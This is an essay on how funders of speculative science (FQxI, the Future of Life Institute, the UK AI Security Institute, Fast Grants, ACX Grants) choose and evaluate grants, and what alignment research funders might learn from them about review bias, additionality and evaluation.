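# What small funders of speculative science can teach alignment grantmakers

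## What funders of speculative science do, and why alignment funders study them

Most funders of science choose projects by peer review, in which researchers from the applicant's field score the proposals and those with the highest scores win funding. Some smaller foundations and special programmes have tried other methods, mostly to back speculative work they expected reviewers to reject. Their experience now interests funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

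An alignment grantmaker's decision usually starts with a pile of proposals. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice charity, puts the haul from a single call at as many as 500 projects, in a field with only a few dozen people to read them. The projects differ in kind as well as in quality. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for anything from credits for running AI models to the launch of new research organisations. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it is the field's largest funder.)

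Grantmakers have no agreed test for ranking speculative proposals. According to 80,000 Hours, they look at the project and the people, and mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors fund projects jointly, says on its home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, that very few signs reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and that applicants can fake most of those. Both organisations have a financial interest here, since 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient and Lightcone Commons charges a fee for running grant rounds, but a funder gains little by admitting that it works largely on instinct.

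### Why ordinary review may turn down unorthodox work

Scientists have long complained about grant review. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists the main complaints: bias, cumulative advantage (people who have won grants win more of them), the difficulty of funding risky research, and waste. For example, if a fellowship pays one year's salary and 300 people each spend a day applying, they spend 300 working days in total, more than the fellowship funds.

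The charge that review panels disfavor risky research rests on how panels work. If a panel averages its five reviewers' scores, a proposal that all five find sound will beat one that two love and three distrust. Reviewers have often built their careers on the methods that an unorthodox applicant wants to replace. They may also ask for preliminary results, which an applicant with a new idea cannot yet have. Reviewers can expect criticism for backing a project that fails, but not for rejecting one that would have led to a discovery, because nobody learns what was missed. These are reasons to expect a bias, but they don't measure it.

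The bias would matter most for high-risk research, which is likely to miss its stated aim but valuable if it succeeds. Some funders seek out such work. In *Our grantmaking process*, a fund for reducing risks from AI compares itself to a venture capital firm, which expects most of its start-ups to fail and hopes that a few will pay for the rest. The fund's example is a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but that would bring a large gain if one of them acted on it. Unlike a cautious panel, a funder who thinks this way should worry more about missing a rare success than about backing failures.

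Even so, a new method won't necessarily be better. Bak-Coleman mainly criticises a recent reform, the Moonshots programme of the Laude Institute, which a venture capitalist launched and which has $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation. A committee picks eight teams for seed grants of $250,000, which are small, short grants to find out whether an idea deserves more money. The teams have six months before they compete for a $10 million award. Bak-Coleman thinks this looks like a start-up accelerator and that the permitted topics lean towards what industry wants, which would replace one bias with another.

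### A field without agreed standards

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within a paradigm, a set of past achievements that its members treat as models of what to study and how. A field that does not yet have one is pre-paradigmatic, and its researchers disagree about its central questions, methods and standards of success. Kuhn's best-known example is the study of light before Newton, when rival schools each built on the phenomena that their own theory explained best and treated the rest as side issues. Alignment researchers often call their own field pre-paradigmatic.

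Suppose a team applies for a grant to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback so that models follow instructions more faithfully. This technique is part of how developers train chatbots. People compare the model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Some alignment researchers would call the project progress, because the model does more of what its users intend and later methods can build on the result. Others would call it almost no progress, because they worry about a future system more capable than the people rating it. A system that had only learned to win approval would also score well, so they can't learn anything about that case from a better score. A few would call the project harmful, because it makes AI products easier to sell and so speeds up their development.

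Reviewers from these camps could agree on every fact about the proposal, including its chance of hitting its targets, and still give it opposite marks. Speculative science doesn't ordinarily pose this problem. An odd idea in protein chemistry will probably fail, but if it works, other chemists will be able to tell.

### How much money there is, and how much of it is for alignment

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, by 80,000 Hours' count. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. The other established funders are much smaller. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, granted about $35 million, and the online platform Manifund granted about $6 million. 80,000 Hours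 guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026. These figures include policy work, advocacy and training courses, so alignment research received only part of the money.

The sums that donors pledged around Anthropic's stock market listing are far larger. The company, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A month earlier, the company had committed 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add 2 per cent for every further 50 per cent rise in the company's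 value. About half the employees also take part in a scheme under which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) gives the rate for early hires as three to one. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the company's documents, quotes Anthropic's own total of roughly 20 per cent of its shares for the public good, which is some $300 billion on paper.

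Alignment researchers can apply for almost none of this money today. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Token Runner found in the stock market filing that the Public Benefit Fund is a company owned by Anthropic, whose board will decide what the fund pays out until the board approves another arrangement. The only use for the fund that Anthropic has described in detail is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company lists AI safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) among the work it keeps in-house. The pledges are also mostly shares, so they shrink if AI companies lose value. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists this risk first.

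The donors may also prefer other causes. In the Associated Press story that AsiaOne republished, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings have influenced many of them, calls the moment a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty. Even Coefficient has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion according to Olson. It has a programme on the risks of AI, but the $50 million it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026) went to 163 local nonprofits for social services, the arts and journalism.

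Forecasts of yearly giving have the same gap, since they cover every cause and don't separate out AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion, though *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. If a twentieth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year, nearly double Coefficient's plan for 2026. If a hundredth did, it would gain $370 million, slightly less than Coefficient, the field's largest funder, gave in 2025. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but someone would have to choose where even the smaller amount goes.

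### Five alternatives to ordinary review

Some funders keep expert panels but change what the panels review or how they review it. The Foundational Questions Institute set up panels for physics too unorthodox for the usual agencies, and other funders have tried double-blind review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

Other programmes decide within days or weeks. Applicants fill in a short form and a few reviewers read it, on the theory that a quick decision is often worth more than a careful ranking.

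A donor can also let individuals decide what to fund. In regranting, the donor gives people called regrantors budgets to grant at their own discretion, so a project needs to convince only one of them. In the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, several evaluators state how valuable each additional dollar to each applicant would be, and software turns their answers into grants.

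Funders that use lotteries give up on ranking proposals finely. Under partial randomisation, reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder then awards some or all of its grants by lot among the rest.

The last approach is to pick people instead of projects and support them for years with few conditions. A researcher funded this way can drop a failing idea or stay with a slow one without asking permission.

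Any funder that looks for neglected work faces adverse selection, because applicants whom informed funders rejected tend to accumulate among those still seeking money. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about this. A proposal that nobody has funded may be a missed opportunity, or several people may have looked at it and seen the same flaw.

### How to tell whether a programme worked

A funding programme can choose better projects than the ones it rejects, and it can help the projects it chooses. People who praise a programme's record tend not to distinguish between these two effects, which require different evidence.

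Whether the money helped is a question of additionality: the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the grant. To measure it for one project, an evaluator would have to see the same project with the grant and without it, which is impossible. So evaluators compare groups. When they set funded projects beside rejected ones, the gap between the two has two sources:

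*observed gap = what the grants added + the head start that the chosen projects already had*

The head start is how much better the chosen projects would have done than the rejected ones if nobody had received a grant. A programme that chooses well has a large head start, so its record is weak evidence of the effect of its grants.

In an invented example, a programme receives 500 applications. Its reviewers reject 300 and rate the other 200 equally good, but the programme can fund only 100, so it draws the winners by lot. It judges each grant after five years, a period called the evaluation horizon. A project counts as a success if it has by then won follow-on funding, meaning later and usually larger funding from other funders. Of the 100 funded projects, 40 succeed. The programme's annual report lists all 40 and compares the funded projects' 40 per cent success rate with the 15 per cent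 rate among the 400 applicants who received nothing, of whom 60 succeeded.

Now divide those 400 into the people who lost the draw and the people whom the reviewers threw out.

| Applicants | Number | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Lost the draw | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Thrown out by reviewers | 300 | 20 | 7% |

If we ignore chance and treat these rates as exact, the reviewers chose well, since the projects they let through succeeded six times as often as those they rejected. The grants added nothing, because projects that lost the draw did just as well without them, presumably with money from elsewhere. The whole 25-point gap came from advantages the projects had before the grants. If the programme had funded its favourite hundred projects without a draw, it would have had the same forty successes but couldn't have found out that it had caused none of them.

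The error can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Suppose a programme picks projects that have a 5 per cent chance of success, and its money raises the chance to 15 per cent. If the rejected projects also succeed 15 per cent of the time, the programme looks useless in comparison, although it causes ten extra successes per hundred grants.

The finding of zero additionality may understate the programme's effect for two reasons. First, a grant that brings a result forward by two years has additionality, but a single count after five years can miss it. 80,000 Hours stresses this point for AI safety, where the opportunity for a project may pass while its founder looks for another funder. Second, if other funders would have paid for the forty successes, the programme freed their money for something else, which is also part of the programme's effect.

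The evidence that funders offer varies widely in strength, and grantee surveys are the weakest kind. A funder can ask the right question ("would you have done this work without us?"), but grantees may want another grant, and they can only guess what they would have done without the funding.

Success stories are slightly better, because an outsider can check that the success happened. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient was the first major philanthropic supporter of David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on protein design. Coefficient deserves credit for choosing him, but the story does not show what Baker, an established professor with other sources of money, would have done without the grant. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, tells a more useful story about two researchers who were leaving a large AI company. Coefficient gave them seed funding to start an organisation,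 and Brewer thinks it would probably have lost them if it had answered more slowly, since both had other job offers. Those offers are a concrete reason to believe that the grant changed something. But the funder chose the story, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

Matched comparisons are much stronger. The evaluator pairs each funded project with an unfunded one of the same field, size and date, whose leader has a similar record, and compares how the two groups fare. But reviewers could see some things the evaluator cannot, such as how well an applicant answered questions, and the evaluator will mistake the effects of any such advantage for effects of the money. A more careful version compares only applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. These two groups should be nearly alike, though the result may not hold for projects far from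 the line.

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence, because the groups then differ only by chance at the start. But it requires large samples when successes are rare, as they are in speculative research. Suppose that one speculative project in a hundred becomes a major discovery, and that a programme's grants double that rate, which would be an excellent result. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and no small foundation makes that many grants. Evaluators therefore tend to measure more common outcomes, such as publications or follow-on funding, and hope that discoveries go along with them. In alignment, people disagree even about what to count, since a paper that makes human feedback work better is a success to some researchers and beside the point to others.

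## Expert review of unorthodox proposals: the Foundational Questions Institute

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) is a US foundation that funds speculative research in physics and cosmology. It picks its grants by peer review, much as government agencies do, but tells reviewers to reward different things.

The case for this approach assumes that reviewers mark down odd proposals mainly because funders ask them which projects will produce sound results. According to FQxI's *FAQs*, its reviewers rate expected scientific impact per dollar, which includes the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success. Suppose one project has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 5 points and another has a 5 per cent chance of a result worth 200. Multiplying gives the first project 4 points and the second 10, but reviewers who reward feasibility will pick the first.

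A funder of speculative physics would also struggle without experts. Fundamental physics attracts many amateur theories, and FQxI asks the public not to send it any. It admits that useful unorthodox ideas are hard to tell from fruitless ones. A new theory has to reproduce everything existing physics gets right, and it takes a physicist to judge whether it might.

Approval by a panel can also help a researcher's career, apart from the money. FQxI thinks many researchers avoid foundational questions for fear of being refused tenure, and departments can count a grant won in open competition in a researcher's favour. For the same reason, FQxI normally pays for only 15 to 40 per cent of a scientist's time, so that grantees keep their conventional research going.

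### From Templeton money to ten rounds of grants

The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre launched the institute in October 2005 with money from the John Templeton Foundation, which is known for trying to reconcile science and religion. *Foundational Questions Institute* (Schwarzschild, 2005) reported that about $6 million would be available over four years and that Tegmark promised to choose grantees independently of Templeton's religious interests.

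The first awards came in July 2006, when 30 physicists won a total of $2.2 million, according to Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006). That is an average of about $73,000 each. The topics included the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and whether the constants of nature change over time. FQxI held a second open call in 2008 and then gave each call a theme, starting with the nature of time in 2010. The theme in 2020 was consciousness.

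Applicants first send a short proposal. A panel of experts screens it for impact and checks that it is on topic, foundational and unconventional. FQxI decides again in each round what counts as unconventional. Applicants who pass write a full proposal, which a larger group of reviewers assesses. FQxI says it wants to fill "a gap, not a shortfall", meaning that the proposals it funds should generally be poor candidates for a National Science Foundation grant. As a result, speculative proposals compete only with each other.

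The institute also runs essay contests, which anyone may enter, partly to find original thinkers. Its small grants for travel and workshops go only to members, and existing members nominate new ones.

FQxI's *Zenith Grants*, its public list of large awards, gives a total of over $27 million. The 231 entries add up to about $26 million, or roughly $113,000 each. Six grants for laboratory work on information and energy, all from 2019, account for $7 million of this, and the other 225 average about $84,500. The programme is now closed, and FQxI will hold another round when it can raise the money.

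### What came of three lines of work

In 2006 FQxI gave Paul Kwiat of the University of Illinois $89,843 for a loophole-free test of Bell's inequalities. Quantum theory predicts that measurements on two entangled particles will be more strongly correlated than they could be if each particle carried fixed properties and no influence travelled faster than light. Experimenters had seen such correlations for decades, but sceptics could object that detectors missed many of the particles or that the measuring stations stood close enough for a signal to pass between them. In 2015 three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment, and Kwiat worked with one of them. The result is well established and has uses in cryptography. But a team in Delft published first, so physicists would have had the answer that year without Kwiat's grant.

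Catalina Curceanu of Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics won $85,000 in 2015 to test collapse theories, and shared another $78,000 in 2020 to test a related theory of consciousness. Collapse theories add a physical process to quantum mechanics that makes particles settle into definite states even when nobody measures them. Many versions predict faint radiation that a quiet enough detector could pick up. In March 2026, physicists using XENONnT, a detector built to look for dark matter, published tighter limits on these theories, and FQxI paid for part of the work. Such projects suit a small funder because a modest grant can pay for a new use of an instrument that somebody else has bought.

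Garrett Lisi had no university post, so two charities handled his grants. FQxI gave him $77,280 in 2006. The next year he published a theory intended to fit every known particle and force into one mathematical structure, called E8, and newspapers around the world covered it. FQxI gave him another $77,222 to develop the theory. In 2010 Jacques Distler and Skip Garibaldi published a proof that no theory of this type can reproduce the known particles. A funder of high-risk research should expect failures like this one, and physicists learned something from it. But FQxI's *Foundational Themes*, which sets out the institute's achievements, does not mention him.

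That page lists only successes, and the prizes on it are weak evidence. Andrei Linde shared a Breakthrough Prize in 2012 and Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel Prize in 2022, but FQxI acknowledges that both prizes were for work done before their FQxI grants. Linde's theory of the early universe dates from the 1980s, and his grant from 2008. The prizes confirm that the panels chose distinguished physicists, who already had an advantage over almost any rejected applicant.

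The totals are also imprecise. FQxI's *How We Make a Difference* credits the grants with "thousands" of papers in one place and "over 1,000" in another. Since a typical grant covers only part of a scientist's time, many of those papers will also have had other funders. FQxI's account of its results does not compare winners with rejected applicants, although the finalists who wrote full proposals and narrowly lost would make a useful comparison group.

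### Were the choices unorthodox?

Physicists disagreed about the first awards within days. Leifer, in *fqxi award announcements*, reported that some bloggers praised the list while others called it too conservative or a waste of time. Carroll, in *Foundational Questioners Announced*, thought it a very good list but could imagine almost all of the proposals winning money from the NSF, the Department of Energy or NASA, though perhaps with more difficulty. If so, FQxI had broken its own rule about filling a gap, and its grants had little additionality. Carroll, a cosmologist, had not applied because he objected to Templeton's aims, so he wasn't a disappointed applicant. (He later won two grants of about $60,000 each.)

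The money may still have changed the work. Leifer, who had won $71,680, looked forward to working on foundations "without having to pretend it has any practical applications in quantum information". He and Carroll could both be right, because an agency might well have funded the same physicists for tamer versions of the same projects. We can't tell how often that would have happened from a list of names and titles.

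The criteria may have led reviewers to favour established researchers. They are meant to reward unconventional ideas, feasibility and the applicant's qualifications, and an eminent professor with a slightly odd idea does well on all three. Leifer replied that a panel can choose only among the proposals it receives, so critics should submit better ones.

FQxI also often funded the same people repeatedly. John Barrow, Raphael Bousso and Wojciech Zurek each won five grants, worth about $1.4 million in all. Ideas that develop slowly may need repeated support, and each grant may have been the best choice in its round. Still, critics of ordinary review complain that it keeps funding past winners.

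### The same founders try it on AI

Tegmark and Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce dangers from powerful technologies. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI used most of the money for the first formal grant competition in AI safety.

FLI took over much of FQxI's procedure, in places almost word for word. Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a two-stage review, the same 15 per cent cap on overheads and the same test of impact per dollar, with the chance of success multiplied by its importance. Like FQxI, it discourages proposals that the NSF would fund. The main change was that projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial instead of more capable. The outside reviewers were anonymous, and in the first stage most were professors of AI, law or economics, according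 to Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications requesting some $100 million, invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and funded 37 projects (Future of Life Institute, 2015). *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the final sum at $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per project. Some grants were much smaller. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported receiving $49,310, which, with $8,700 from another funder, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

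Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round and wrote two reviews of it. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praises the panel but describes a problem with budgets. The call had suggested grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but FLI, on the advice of the first-round reviewers, then told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants complained that long proposals for so little money were hardly worth writing. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy had not been able to ask them why, but it thought their withdrawal might partly explain why the winners included few projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

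Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals. Ten reached the second stage, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that the ten would probably have been rejected in the first stage without him. So about one grant in nine may have depended on a single reviewer's enthusiasm, which averaging the scores would have diluted.

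Reviewers in a young field also tend to know the applicants. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two research analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator then closely tied to Open Philanthropy. One applicant was a paid adviser and a friend of several staff members. Funders can declare such ties and ask people to step aside, but in 2015 they would have had trouble finding qualified reviewers who had none.

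By April 2017 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway, and some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead without funding. This review is better evidence than a list of papers because it considered whether individual projects would have happened anyway. But the judgments came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition, had not studied the projects in depth and said he had little confidence in his ratings. FLI's staff also read the review before publication.

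Eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line until Open Philanthropy added its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is no evidence that the panel had run out of good proposals, though eight reports are too few to tell whether its ranking near the line predicted how well projects would do.

Open Philanthropy became more worried that academics would relabel work they already planned to do as AI safety. FLI had foreseen this and warned that it would not fund or renew repackaged mainstream projects. It also required yearly reports. Relabelling is hard to avoid when a funder wants to attract established researchers to a new subject, because the people best able to do the work already have their own research programmes.

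### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a much larger competition with several partners in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners joined and raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The average was about £450,000 per project, several times FQxI's.

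Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers assessed whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. These criteria are closer to ordinary review than FQxI's test is. Proposals had to go beyond small improvements, but they also needed a realistic plan and tangible outputs, and applicants did not have to show that nobody else would fund them. AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones. This protects public money, but it suits research that a team can plan step by step. A group that discovers partway through that its idea is wrong has to renegotiate.

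The most useful addition, intended for outsiders, gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor who knew the field. A panel that excluded the sponsors then judged the result. A mathematician or economist who has never worked on alignment may have the right tools for one of its problems but not know which one. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and the string theorist Eva Silverstein, who was among FQxI's first grantees. Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Sponsors might also steer newcomers towards problems that AISI already favours.

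At both AISI and FLI, only a small minority of applicants reached detailed expert review. AISI made about 700 of its roughly 740 rejections at the first stage, where applicants had 500 words to explain the problem and their idea. In FLI's competition, roughly 225 of the 263 rejections came at the first stage. An unfamiliar idea therefore had to survive a quick reading of a short summary before experts reviewed it in detail. Anyone who wants panels to be kinder to unorthodox work should examine that first reading most closely.

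The projects have run for a year at most, so it is too early to judge them. When UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Should funders publish a scoring system?

FQxI, FLI and AISI all told applicants what reviewers would look for, but not how many points each quality was worth. Some critics of AI safety funders, including rejected applicants, think funders should publish the point values too. They made this argument about governance grants, which pay for policy research and lobbying, not about grants for technical work.

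In fields such as services for homeless people, a programme may earn a set number of points for the share of its clients who find housing or get health insurance. This requires the funder to decide in advance what matters most. Grantmakers who used to be researchers may favour research without noticing it, and scoring every proposal on the same scale makes that harder. Applicants can see what to aim for, and outsiders can argue with the weights. The funder can still overrule a score, as long as somebody writes down why. If applicants start to game the scores, for instance by holding pointless meetings with legislators' staff, the funder can score the quality of the meetings too.

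Grantmakers who reject scoring systems compare themselves to investors in start-ups. A scoring system can reward competence, a good record and a clear plan, but a project with all three can still rest on a mistaken idea of the problem. These grantmakers would rather form their own view of what matters, predict how each project will turn out and learn from the predictions they get wrong. They also fear that applicants would tailor their proposals to the scoring criteria. They think fixed points work for housing because everyone agrees that people should end up housed.

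The reply is stronger for alignment than for governance. A lobbying group can at least count the bills it helped to change, even if people disagree about how much each bill matters. An alignment funder that gave ten points for making models follow instructions would be taking a side in the dispute over whether that is progress, however careful its scoring. If it relied on instinct instead, it would still be taking a side, but applicants couldn't see which.

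The reply also doesn't justify having nothing in writing. Reviewers from every camp can judge whether a budget is sensible, whether a team has the skills it needs and whether the work would go ahead without the grant, and a funder could score those points openly. On other questions, it could ask each reviewer to record a prediction and the reasons for it. Grantmakers who say they learn from their mistakes would need such a record anyway, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were.

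Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, its 2025 call for technical research, shows that a funder can tell applicants its priorities without using a points system. It listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks and entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. It also acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. Researchers with a radically new approach had reason to dislike the list, but they could see before applying how the funder ranked their kind of work.

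## Decisions within days: Fast Grants and the programmes it inspired

Applicants to the Alignment Project waited up to seven months to learn whether they had won a grant. In the spring of 2020 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought scientists studying COVID-19 needed decisions sooner than that. A five-minute phone call between them led to Fast Grants, as Stiffman reported in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (2023). The bioengineer Patrick Hsu was the third founder.

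In a 2021 article for the online magazine Future, the founders wrote that they had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. With so many people dying each day, the founders thought even a small speed-up was worth funding. They also objected to how much time good scientists spend asking for money. In a survey of their grantees, 57 per cent of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

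A quick funder will make some worse choices, and whether the time saved justifies them depends on how fast the work loses value. Suppose a careful review takes six months longer than a quick one and picks projects that are 20 per cent more valuable on average. If a result loses 1 per cent of its value with each month of delay, the careful funder comes out about 13 per cent ahead. If it loses 10 per cent a month, the careful funder comes out 36 per cent behind. The two break even at a loss of about 3 per cent a month.

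### How Fast Grants worked

The founders launched the programme about ten days after they had the idea. They ran it from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Cowen already had a small-grants programme, Emergent Ventures. Applicants had to lead their own research group and already be working on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in. According to the University of Guelph's *Fast Grants for COVID-19 Science*, a project had to be able to help within six months, and reviewers preferred cheap projects with quick results. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000.

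The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. They received 4,000 serious ones within a week, had to close the form for a time, and ended with more than 6,000. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers and from leading universities and laboratories, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or four to eight minutes per application. At least three people read every funded proposal, but they didn't have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, so a sceptical majority could not block an idea as it can when a panel averages its scores.

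The first winners heard within 48 hours and received the money a few days later. Later rounds took up to two weeks, partly because reviewers wanted to look at earlier results. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) describes the case of Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician who applied on 6 April 2020, was approved on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. Grantees could change their plans as long as they stayed on COVID-19. In return, they sent a one-paragraph update each month and posted their papers publicly before peer review.

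By January 2022 the programme had given more than $50 million to over 260 projects, or about $190,000 each. Roughly one in 23 applicants received a grant. If each form took half an hour, applicants spent only about 12 hours in total for every grant awarded.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

The founders asked grantees how much the money had sped up their work. Thirty-two per cent said by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant. The founders give these figures without saying how many people answered or what the response rate was. *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, Cowen's summary on Marginal Revolution, doesn't say either. If half of 260 grantees replied, for example, about 83 said the work depended on the grant. The true share among all grantees could be anywhere from 32 to 82 per cent, depending on what the other half would have said.

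Even if every grantee had answered the survey, it would not establish additionality, because grantees can only guess what they would have done without the grant. The founders concede that most might have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. Even where a project would have died without the grant, another laboratory might have found the same answers, since many were looking for them in 2020. The survey also left out the roughly 5,700 applicants whom Fast Grants rejected. Some of them must have come close to winning, and their progress would have been a much better guide to what would have happened without the grants.

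SalivaDirect, a saliva test developed at Yale, is the Fast Grants founders' favourite example. The team found that saliva worked as well as the deep nasal swabs that were then scarce. According to the founders, the team could not get timely funding from its own School of Public Health, despite Yale's endowment of over $30 billion. This is better evidence than a survey answer because it identifies a likely funder that did not pay in time. But it is the founders' own account, and the National Basketball Association and its players' union also paid for some of the research. US regulators had authorised a saliva test from Rutgers University in April 2020, four months before they authorised Yale's. Without the Fast Grants money, people could still have taken saliva tests, though a cheap version that other laboratories could copy might have come later.

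John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, has a more convincing claim to additionality. He told Borthwick that the terms of his cancer grants barred him from using the money to turn his cancer-fighting viruses into a COVID-19 vaccine. Fast Grants paid for the work, and the early data helped him win a larger Canadian government grant. But his team didn't publish its results, which were in mice and monkeys, until December 2021, about a year after other vaccines had reached the public. So even a grant that makes a project possible can do little to solve the problem it was meant for.

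The largest grant went to the TOGETHER trial, which tested existing drugs against COVID-19. One of its leaders, Edward Mills, said that no traditional source would have funded it and that fast money helped the team start recruiting patients in Brazil. In 2021 the trial reported that the antidepressant fluvoxamine cut hospital admissions by up to 30 per cent, and Borthwick counted this among the programme's successes. A few months later the US Food and Drug Administration declined to authorise the drug for COVID-19 because it was not persuaded that the drug improved the outcomes that mattered most. The trial also found that ivermectin, which many people were then taking, did not help, and this finding has held up better than the fluvoxamine result.

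Fast Grants couldn't speed up the steps that followed its decisions. It funded several drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. The founders also say the programme did not affect how soon vaccines arrived.

### Why speed was possible in 2020

Everyone involved wanted to end the pandemic, so reviewers did not need to debate what a good result would be. They could ask whether a project would help within six months, and they would often know by the end of the year whether it had. The methods were also mostly familiar, and a biologist can judge in minutes whether a laboratory that already sequences viruses could sequence more.

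Other institutions had also done much of the checking. Each applicant had a university post, a laboratory and a publication record, and ethics boards still had to approve any work on patients. The founders say they picked the most obvious bets, which established funders had been too slow to take. If that's right, the evidence from Fast Grants is mainly about good projects that lacked money, and we can learn much less from it about how well a few minutes' reading can sort strange ideas from bad ones.

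The founders did not recommend 48-hour decisions for everything. Quick grants existed before Fast Grants, including small exploratory ones that staff at the US National Science Foundation can approve without outside reviewers. But Fast Grants made the idea fashionable, and Borthwick describes new programmes in ageing research and genetics that drew on it. Mills doubted that large agencies could copy it with their existing staff.

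### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced his first ACX Grants in December 2021, after taking advice from Cowen. He had planned to give away $250,000, but outside donors added $1.3 million. Volunteers with knowledge of each field rated the proposals from 656 applicants, and Alexander made all the final decisions. He aimed to answer within a month or two. The blog's *ACX Grants Results* lists 38 winners, whose grants ranged from $1,000 for a chemical hazard symbol to $150,000 for a deworming drug and averaged about $43,000.

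He had a harder job than the Fast Grants reviewers because his applicants shared no goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, he describes trying to compare $60,000 for computer simulations of antibiotics with $60,000 for research on gender norms. He recruited five people, some through friends, to evaluate the biology proposals. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, although on three proposals one evaluator gave the highest possible mark and another gave the lowest. His own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. This was a good reason to rely on them, though experts who agree can still be wrong.

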